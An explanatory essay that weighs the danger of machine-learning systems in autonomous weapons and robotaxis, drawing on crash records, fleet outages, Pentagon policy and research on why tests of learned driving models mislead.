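# Judging the danger of AI in autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles

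## The concern and the systems it is about

In autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles, software makes choices that soldiers and drivers used to make. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated limits, without needing a human driver. Engineers build much of the newer software in both with machine learning, training it on examples instead of writing out its rules.

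Critics hold that armed forces and companies are putting this software to use faster than anyone can establish how dangerous it is. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Armed forces and companies are putting AI into weapons and vehicles quickly.
2. Existing tests cannot show how dangerous these systems are.
3. No agreed standard fills the gap.
4. An error by one of these systems can do grave harm.

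Therefore regulators should act before deployment goes further.

AI researchers and international organisations have long warned of the dangers of AI in weapons, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Mary Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency who has also designed unmanned systems, gives a similar warning about self-driving cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth disputes the concern about weapons, arguing that moving too slowly is the greater risk. The robotaxi companies Waymo, Zoox and Tesla claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

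Neither reply denies every premise. Hegseth accepts the first. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in September 2026, in a speech covered by Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He went on to announce a new command, but a critic could use the same sentence to argue for restraint. He and the critic would disagree about an unstated premise that the argument needs, that holding back does less harm than going ahead. Holding back on weapons brings military disadvantage if rivals do not hold back too. Holding back on self-driving cars means more crashes caused by human drivers, if the cars really are safer drivers. Cummings grants some of this. She sees clear advantages in putting AI into cars and wants more government oversight, but she calls it irresponsible to ask for a ban or even a pause.

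The word "regulators" also refers to different bodies for vehicles and weapons. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road vehicles. No such outside agency licenses weapons, so for weapons the word has to mean defence ministries themselves, legislatures, or states acting together by treaty.

### From sensor to action

A self-driving car repeats a short cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw readings. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training, turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a step called perception. Other software predicts where each object will go next and plans a path around them, and a controller converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Cummings explains that the network is trained for perception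 on images labelled with what they show, such as a car, a pedestrian or a tree. Its output is a statistical estimate. Nobody wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no rule to check to see how the network will classify a pedestrian unlike those in the training images.

Two crashes that Cummings describes show how errors get into the chain. In March 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and the system had rejected lidar data that placed the bus correctly. In June 2022 another Cruise car detected an oncoming vehicle, but its software predicted that the vehicle would turn, which was physically impossible at that speed. The Cruise car braked halfway through its own left turn and the other vehicle hit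 it. Both cases are too old to be much evidence about present cars, though the chain still has the same general shape.

Weapons use a similar chain with a different last step. According to *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, the computer vision in weapons and vehicles is much alike, though the training data may differ. A weapon does not need learned perception, however. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence finds objects by radar and uses their direction and speed to work out whether they are worth intercepting. Small drones like those now flying in Ukraine do rely on learned vision. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes a setup in which a vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap single-board computer, determines in a split second whether something is a target, while distant data centres do the rest of the processing.

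That division of labour makes it harder to say which software is "in" a weapon. OpenAI says publicly that it keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons by running them only in the cloud. Anthropic, a rival AI company, rejects this reasoning because battlefield drones can use cloud models while they have a connection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers today's most advanced models too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, though he does not object to such weapons in principle.

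### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels by how driving is divided between the human and the system. At Level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, while the human watches the road throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over, because if something goes wrong it brings the vehicle to a safe state by itself, usually by stopping. A Level 5 system does the same, with no restrictions on where or when it can drive.

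Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which a system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human remains responsible for driving. Robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel are at Level 4. The levels describe how driving duties are divided, not how well the system performs them, so a Level 4 car may be more or less safe than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver. Cars with driver assistance are far more numerous than cars that drive themselves, and news reports often fail to distinguish between them. The safety record of either kind is poor evidence about the safety of the other.

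The restrictions that separate Level 4 from Level 5 make up the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and light for which the makers designed the system. Waymo's cars work only in limited and carefully mapped locations, according to Transformer. The domain is different from a company's service area. In November 2026 Waymo's Los Angeles service area still excluded trips to the city's main airport, and the obstacle seems to be an agreement with the airport rather than anything the car cannot handle. Waymo's latest vehicle, the Ojai, has better equipment for extreme weather, which should widen the domain.

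A self-driving taxi company can suspend service in a snowstorm, but an army whose autonomous weapons have similar limits has less control over where and when it fights. Its opponent also has a strong incentive to fight in conditions those weapons can't handle.

### From guided weapons to autonomous ones

Weapons had some autonomy long before machine learning. With an ordinary guided missile, a person chooses the target and the missile steers itself there. *Warfare* sorts weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of deciding and firing. A pistol is an in-the-loop weapon because it fires only when somebody pulls the trigger. A self-aiming rifle is an on-the-loop weapon because it may time its own shot, but only at a target a person has picked. Out-of-the-loop weapons select and engage targets by themselves after activation. *Warfare* gives established systems as examples, including the sentry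 gun, Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles. People may be able to supervise such weapons and switch them off, but they cannot follow events at the machine's speed.

The US Department of Defense, which its present leadership calls the Department of War, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive prohibits neither kind. It requires both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not specify what level is appropriate.

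US submissions to the United Nations define autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports the usual objection that this wording could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Other proposed definitions are too narrow. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations with no human involved, which excludes most weapons that exist or soon will.

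Autonomous weapons are hard to define, partly for technical reasons. A 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Transformer quotes, found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. The definition also affects states' interests, because a treaty would restrict whatever it covers. A state that relies on automatic ship guns or missile defences has reason to resist wording that includes them, and a state that wants few restrictions has reason to favour a definition that no existing system meets. About 130 countries have indicated some form of support for a legally binding instrument, but Russia, Israel and the United States have not.

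Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose judging military systems by their behaviour rather than their labels. They would place a system under special oversight if it meets two criteria. It must depend on machine learning that brings particular risks, such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings, and the learned part must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a human. The choice of test strongly affects which systems are included. The Harpy, an Israeli drone of the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, is an early autonomous weapon on the usual definition, but it would not meet their criteria because it uses simple tracking functions. Planning software that recommends targets to an officer would meet them, although the Pentagon would not call it an autonomous weapon.

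### Robotaxis in service

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. It was running in 15 US cities in early November 2026. Two months earlier, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) put the figure at 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes. The common figure of about 4,000 cars appears in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which relays a report by the news site Semafor. Citing people familiar with the company's plans, Semafor also gives targets of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. To meet the 2026 target, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks, which seems somewhat doubtful. Its growth so far is easier to establish. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News'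 *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

The Chinese company Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to its stock exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It aims to have 3,500 in 20 cities worldwide by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* Its service in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, and its fully driverless commercial service in Shenzhen includes the city's airport. In Europe it is at a much earlier stage, with driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb and road tests in Manchester.

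Baidu's city count should be read the same way. Its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had a "footprint" of 30 cities by October 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, an account of the company's quarterly results. The 30 include Dubai, where fully driverless cars carry paying passengers, but Baidu is still testing in London and Hong Kong. Uber plans 2,000 robotaxis in about 20 cities by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*.

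The first premise holds for robotaxis even if we ignore every target. Waymo and Pony AI together have somewhat under 7,000 vehicles, which is few compared with the number of cars with driver assistance, but Waymo's rides rose tenfold in only about two years.

### Autonomy in armed forces

Publicly available figures on military AI measure projects, money and organisation more than weapons in use. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten of them, and some reported requirements that were inconsistent with the Pentagon's own guidelines. The ten projects included surveillance processing and aids to tactical decisions as well as automatic target identification, so the figure of 300 is not a count of autonomous weapons.

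The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 suggests a sharp change of pace. It includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. That would be more than two hundred times as much, though Congress may grant less.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the US military. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, will prepare for it. Military Times reports that the plan is to test systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat, and then decide which to expand. The Pentagon wants the command running by October 2027 but first needs Congress's approval, according to Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The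 announcement is good evidence of intent, but it has not yet added any weapons to the field.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled a table of 26 military systems from public data from 2019 to 2024 and marked 14 as deployed. They included systems with documented "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", a much broader criterion than the ability to select and attack targets without human involvement. Four of the 14 are command software, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven and Israel's Lavender. The table supports the claim that militaries use AI widely, but it cannot show how many of them let a machine choose whom to attack.

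The gap between drone use and autonomy is widest in the war in Ukraine. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but that estimate includes drones flown by remote control. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, has been widely used, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues say only that it "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. They say the Estonian THeMIS ground vehicle has autonomous navigation and "potentially" autonomous targeting.

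Companies under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt have supplied Ukraine with a drone called the Bumblebee. A human selects the target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. Under the Pentagon's directive, that makes it semi-autonomous. According to Transformer, the drone has a short battery life and is less accurate than a skilled human pilot. Transformer also cites a New York Times finding from early 2026 that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target independently, with real endurance, had "yet to appear".

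## What it means to call such a system dangerous

Before checking the critics' premises, we need to separate several things that the word "dangerous" covers. A hazard is a condition that can cause harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Exposure is how often people are in a position where the hazard could hurt them. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and in the simplest case it is a product:

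risk = exposure × chance of harm at each exposure × severity

On 23 January 2026 a child came out from behind a tall SUV into the path of a Waymo robotaxi near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries, according to Thubron in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. The hazard was a car moving past children it could not detect. Exposure was high because it was school drop-off time, and the braking kept severity low.

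Waymo cites a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so that impact would have carried more than five times as much energy as the robotaxi's. But the model puts the human in the same situation as the robotaxi, and a careful driver might already have been going slower than the robotaxi's 17 mph outside a school. Even without getting better at recognising children, the car could reduce severity by driving more slowly there and reduce exposure by taking another route at drop-off time.

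### Three questions behind one word

Someone who calls robotaxis dangerous may mean that they often hurt people, that they could hurt a great many people in a single day, or that they will become more dangerous than they are now. A system can be dangerous in one of these senses without being dangerous in the others.

To find out how often a system does harm now, we need to know how much harm it does, how much it is used, and the same figures for whatever it replaces. Robotaxi companies can supply much of this as crash rates per mile. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which relays a CNN investigation, reports that Waymo's data show its cars causing far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. CNN also found that the cars disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, which a count of serious injuries leaves out.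 For an autonomous weapon, we would need to know how many attacks it made, whom it hit, and whom soldiers would have hit with other weapons, but the public figures on military AI include none of this.

A record of ordinary operation is much less useful for judging the worst plausible failure, because a fleet that has never been through an earthquake has no record of how it handles one. Better evidence would come from working out what all the units depend on, running drills in which those things fail, and studying near misses. After a power cut stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly" (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Critics who call a failure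 plausible should be able to name a mechanism that would produce it, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe.

How dangerous a system could become is even harder to judge, because the system changes. After a software update, last year's driving data comes from a somewhat different system. Wider use means more vehicles and unfamiliar places, and greater autonomy removes a person who may have been catching errors. Judging the future danger requires a record of what each update changed, new tests after important changes, and signs that support staff and emergency plans are keeping up with the fleet's growth.

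A weapon may become more autonomous with only a change of setting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air for a target and then crashes into it, may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that the AI carries out. Its record in one mode is poor evidence of how it will perform in the other.

### When harm is the purpose

Unlike a self-driving car, a weapon must be able to hurt people to do its job, so the number of people it kills doesn't measure the danger that critics have in mind. They worry about harm to the wrong people, such as civilians, surrendering soldiers or the weapon's own side. They also worry about loss of control, when operators cannot stop or redirect the weapon, and about escalation that no government chose.

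A recogniser can score well on labelled pictures and still flag mostly civilian vehicles on a road. The score alone therefore doesn't measure harm to the wrong people, though it makes that harm look like the easiest of these to measure. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles using a road are military, and a recogniser correctly flags 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 9.5 military vehicles and 49.5 civilian ones (5 per cent of 990), so about 50 of the 59 vehicles it flags are civilian.

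The recogniser has performed exactly as its scores promised. Most of its flags are wrong because there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one. With a different mix of traffic, the same scores give very different results:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
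| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |

On the road with 10 military vehicles, the recogniser would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for even half of its flags to be right.

The harm also depends on what happens after the software flags a vehicle. If analysts check each flagged vehicle with a different sensor, the software has cut their work from 1,000 vehicles to 59 and has probably missed at most one military vehicle. If a weapon fires at every flagged vehicle, it attacks about 50 civilian ones. Running the recogniser a second time before firing would help less than one might hope, because a lorry that resembles a missile launcher in one video frame probably resembles one in the next.

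A commander also cannot assume that the error rate will stay at 5 per cent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. If the false-alarm rate doubled, the recogniser would flag 99 civilian vehicles instead of about 50. So we cannot judge danger from a test score without also knowing how many civilians are present, how closely conditions match the test, and what happens after the system flags a vehicle.

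### Escalation between states

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* explains how such weapons could start or widen a conflict. AI systems tend to be brittle, meaning that they work badly in circumstances their makers didn't prepare them for. The paper argues that this matters especially in a crisis, when avoiding war may depend on judging the other side's intentions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back.

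Even a weapon that works as designed could be dangerous, because the other side can't tell whether a government intended the weapon's actions. It may assume hostile intent as a precaution. If both sides have autonomous weapons, the weapons may respond to each other, and attack and counterattack could follow faster than people can intervene.

The main objection is that governments also don't want weapons that might start a war they did not choose, so they have good reason to test their weapons, keep them away from tense borders and leave the first shot to people. Uncrewed weapons might calm some crises, since shooting down a drone kills nobody on board.

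*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* accepts that states ordinarily have an incentive to test weapons, but argues that a security dilemma can weaken it. In a security dilemma, one state's military investment makes other states feel less safe, so they invest more too. AI makes this worse because rivals can count tanks but cannot see software, and because weapons that act at machine speed seem to favor whoever strikes first. A state that fears falling behind may then deploy weapons before testing them properly. Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk suggests the pressure is real, though it does not prove the Pentagon will skip tests.

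Another weakness of the objection is that a state can test its own weapon for years but can't test it against a rival's secret software, and a rapid exchange of fire would come from the two systems interacting. Good incentives therefore protect better against weapons that are unreliable in themselves than against weapons that interact badly. The escalation argument is strongest where hostile forces face each other in peacetime, at a border or at sea. In a war already under way, a drone that hits the wrong lorry may kill innocent people, but it is less likely to start a new conflict. Nobody has a sound basis for saying how often unintended escalation would happen, so the argument is about worst cases and can't be used to estimate the average harm.

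### When a whole fleet fails at once

Self-driving cars are also vulnerable to rare, large common-cause failures, in which many cars fail together because they share the same software, data or dependency. Averages can hide this risk. Suppose one car in a fleet of 1,000 breaks down every day, while a second fleet of the same size has no breakdowns for 999 days and then every car stops on the thousandth. Both fleets average one breakdown a day. One tow truck could handle the first fleet's breakdowns, but no city could quickly clear 1,000 stopped cars. The second fleet would also have had a perfect record through day 999.

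Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for an answer before proceeding.

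This worked for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. From noon to 11 p.m. its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

All of Waymo's cars relied on the same group of remote assistants. Waymo told a city hearing that about 70 were on duty at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the power cut, or roughly 36 for each assistant. A modest rise in demand can overload such a system. Suppose, for illustration, that each assistant can answer one request a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 80, the backlog grows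 by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request joins a queue of 300 and waits more than four minutes.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might mean moving particular cars first. He suggests that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo's filing mentions only the surge in requests. In either case, many cars depended on the same system, and it failed them on the same evening.

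A fleet can fail in this way and keep a low crash rate, because a car waiting at a junction hasn't crashed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Stopped cars would mainly harm other people. At 5:46 p.m., San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). A death in that fire would probably not have counted as a robotaxi crash. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes a worse case, in which hundreds of frozen robotaxis block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire.

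On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Baidu's cars had by then covered more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. That distance is substantial evidence about ordinary driving, but it gave the city no warning of the outage.

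The 凤凰网科技 column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) claims that the cars lost their link to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. The explanation for the stoppage is unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published a cause when its cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the column is right, stopping in place, a sensible precaution for one car, became a hazard when a hundred cars did it at once.

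Waymo's requests for confirmation were also a precaution, which the company introduced early in its deployment and which had worked in smaller power cuts. After the December failure, it began sending the whole fleet an update with more information about outages and set up an alert for sudden rises in requests. But on 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco still stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

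Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm flooded streets in November, then paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an incident registry, lists only two stranded cars. One storm is weak evidence, but taking cars off the road reduces exposure even to failures nobody has foreseen.

In all these cases the cars stopped, which is roughly what engineers want a car to do when it can't continue. A common-cause failure is more severe when the cars keep driving. The updates a company uses to correct all its cars can also spread a mistake to all of them. If an update made cars slightly overestimate the gap in oncoming traffic before a turn, every car that received it would tend to make the same error at the same kind of junction, in every city, until somebody noticed. Sending updates to a few cars first limits the damage, provided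 the fault appears quickly and in the places where those cars drive.

An intruder who took control of the update system could cause worse harm, because they could choose what goes wrong and when. We can't estimate how likely this is from past mileage, since it depends on attackers and on the company's security. We would need to know who can send updates, how quickly the company can withdraw one, and whether the cars can reach a safe place without outside help.

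Weapons that share software have the same weakness. If the recognition software mistakes a common farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, every drone that uses it will tend to make the same mistake, and an enemy who learns to fool one drone may be able to fool them all. If someone hacked the drones, their operators would lose control of them. A robotaxi that loses contact can pull over, but an armed drone in flight has no equally safe way to stop.

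## Why passing tests does not show a learning-based system is safe

The critics' argument relies heavily on the claim that existing tests cannot show how dangerous these systems are. Tests of ordinary machines can show a great deal because engineers also know how the machines work. For example, to prevent people from falling into a lift shaft, engineers might require the doors to stay shut unless the lift is within 10 millimetres of the landing. They trace this requirement to the parts that carry it out, a position sensor and a line of code that compares two numbers. Then they test near the limit, at perhaps 9, 10 and 11 millimetres.

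They hardly need to test at 300 millimetres, because they can see from the code that it treats 300 the same way as 11. A few tests therefore show what the doors will do at every position, provided the sensor works. If a programmer later changes that line, the trace shows which tests to repeat.

Safety engineers generally state a system's requirements and assumptions, then verify that it works correctly whenever the assumptions hold, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024). With a learned component, many of the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the design of the network. The choice of test data adds hidden assumptions about where the system will operate. Nobody wrote these assumptions down, so engineers cannot review them one by one.

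### Where learned components break the method

Nobody can define a pedestrian completely in terms of pixels or lidar points, so "brake for pedestrians" is less definite than the rule about lift doors. The definition would have to cover a man carrying a mattress and a woman lying in the road. The network learns from labelled pictures instead, so the requirement becomes a score on more labelled pictures.

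"Combatant" is harder still, because you can't always tell from someone's appearance whether they are one. A soldier who has just surrendered looks much as he did a minute earlier, but attacking him is now unlawful. Buildings raise the same difficulty. Cummings's *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* describes a plant in Iraq that the United States bombed in 1991. The plant had a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant was a biological weapons facility, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Training a network on more pictures of factories would not help, because people don't agree on the right label.

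Testers also cannot anticipate every situation. In 2023 the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone after a Russian jet flew close to it, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. According to Cummings, the drone had no rules for protecting itself, and communication delays kept its remote operators from stepping in. Conventional software can also lack a needed rule, but a reviewer can read its rules and notice that none covers a hostile jet. A neural network produces an answer for any input, however unlike its training data. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, warns that targeting algorithms will be both wrong and confident outside their training environment.

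*Fail2Drive* (2026) measured the effect of such distribution shift on driving models. It used matched pairs of simulated routes. One route in each pair resembled the training routes, and the other added something unfamiliar, such as a new layout or unusual behaviour by other road users. The success rate of seven recent models fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the unfamiliar routes. Because the routes in each pair were otherwise alike, the added element is the likely cause.

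Other failures stay hidden until several unusual things happen together. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street at night, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It then drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings (2026) notes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that these cars have no sensors for objects beneath them. The car's accelerometers had registered a collision, but the software had lost track of the woman.

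A test programme would probably cover pedestrians at night, emergency braking and pulling over after a collision separately, but covering combinations of such conditions is much harder. Twenty conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in more than a million ways, and testers can only include the conditions they have thought of.

### Tests of end-to-end driving models

Many newer driving models are end-to-end, meaning one network turns camera images directly into a planned path. Vision-language-action models also process language and can describe what they are doing. These designs may have no separate list of detected objects for engineers to check, so testing depends more on how the model drives.

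In an open-loop test, the model receives a recording of real driving and proposes a path, but its choices don't affect what it sees next. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that they can't measure how errors accumulate or whether a model recovers from them. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator because a failure on the road could kill someone.

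The two kinds of test can give very different results. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores short planned paths, the four models with a score successfully planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns. When all six models had to drive turns in three simulators built from recordings of real streets, they passed only 36 per cent on average. The cars most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and seldom because of other traffic.

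The results also depended on the simulator, as these pass rates from Gao and colleagues show:

| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Replay of the recorded human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The simulators contain different turns, which may explain part of the disagreement between their results. But models tended to do best in the simulator their makers had used for development or reported results on, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with that simulator. Testing WA-JEPA only in HUGSIM would have given a much better impression of it than testing it in AlpaSim.

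Passing a test once was weak evidence that a model would pass again, even in the same simulator. Gao and colleagues ran each turn in the HUGSIM simulator from eight starts that differed slightly in position, angle and speed. Most of the models they analysed had mixed results on 23 to 41 per cent of turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction made three models fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise passed.

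Cummings overstates the case in attributing such variation to neural networks giving different outputs every time, even for the same input. A trained network normally computes the same output from exactly the same input, unless its designers add randomness, as they do in most chatbots. But this consistency is of little help to testers on the road, because a car never receives exactly the same camera images twice.

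Updates cause another problem. Further training changes the numbers inside a network, and Ullrich and colleagues conclude that this invalidates earlier proofs about the network's behaviour. Gao and colleagues trained their own model to recover after a push at a junction. The retrained model handled 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data, but its pass rate on turns in HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower than that version's. It also drove cleanly through only two of the 12 Odyssey turns that the original model had driven cleanly. An engineer who repeated only the push test would have approved the update without seeing these failures. The retrained model had come to depend more on the map route supplied to it, which in Odyssey could be metres from the lane.

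Vision-language-action models can explain their driving, but a model can describe slowing for a cyclist while planning a path that doesn't slow. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes the need for tests that penalise such mismatches. Without such tests, a sensible explanation is poor evidence of sensible driving.

All of this research concerns publicly released models, and robotaxi companies have other software and safeguards around theirs. The research is therefore better evidence of how far to trust the tests than of how well a Waymo drives.

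### What Cummings expects in weapons

Armed forces rarely publish their AI's failures, so Cummings uses self-driving cars as evidence about weapons. Her paper, written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, divides crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

| Failure | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | A car brakes for an obstacle that doesn't exist, and the driver behind hits it |
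| Unexpected action by others | 33% | The impact that threw a pedestrian in front of the Cruise car |
| Missed detection | 10% | Waymo cars running into poles and gates |
| Planning mistake | 7% | A car takes a path that doesn't allow for how a bicycle moves |

She expects weapons to suffer from similar failures, including false detections (which she calls hallucinations), bad plans, and poor handling of uncertainty. She reports that in the Cruise case, the software predicted a collision at least seven seconds beforehand, yet the car sped up. A cautious human would have slowed down even without knowing exactly what was about to happen.

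According to Cummings, developers had anticipated the missed detections and planning mistakes, which together make up only 17 per cent of the crashes. She calls simulation alone inadequate mainly because the more common failures emerged after the cars were on real roads. A simulator contains what its builders thought to include, and they cannot deliberately include a cause of false braking that nobody understands. A weapon that had passed only simulated tests could therefore have unknown faults when used in combat. Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges, sharing the cost with companies, and to agree on specific test protocols.

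The 50 per cent figure is the least secure part of Cummings's evidence. It is the share of self-driving cars' crashes in which another vehicle hit them from behind, and the share for human drivers is about 30 per cent. The difference doesn't establish that the cars braked for nothing, because having fewer crashes of other kinds also raises the share. If human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them, a robotaxi that is hit from behind 30 times over the same distance but has only 30 other crashes would have a share of 50 per cent. Cummings also wrote in 2025 that false detections had caused about twice as many crashes as missed ones, but the 2026 shares imply five times as many. The data are from 2023, when Cruise was still operating.

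Her argument against relying on simulation could still work if the figure were much lower, since it requires only that developers first recognised some important failures on the road. Evidence from outside driving also supports it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of researchers, describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Some of the arm's requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but tests on a physical version revealed hardware limits.

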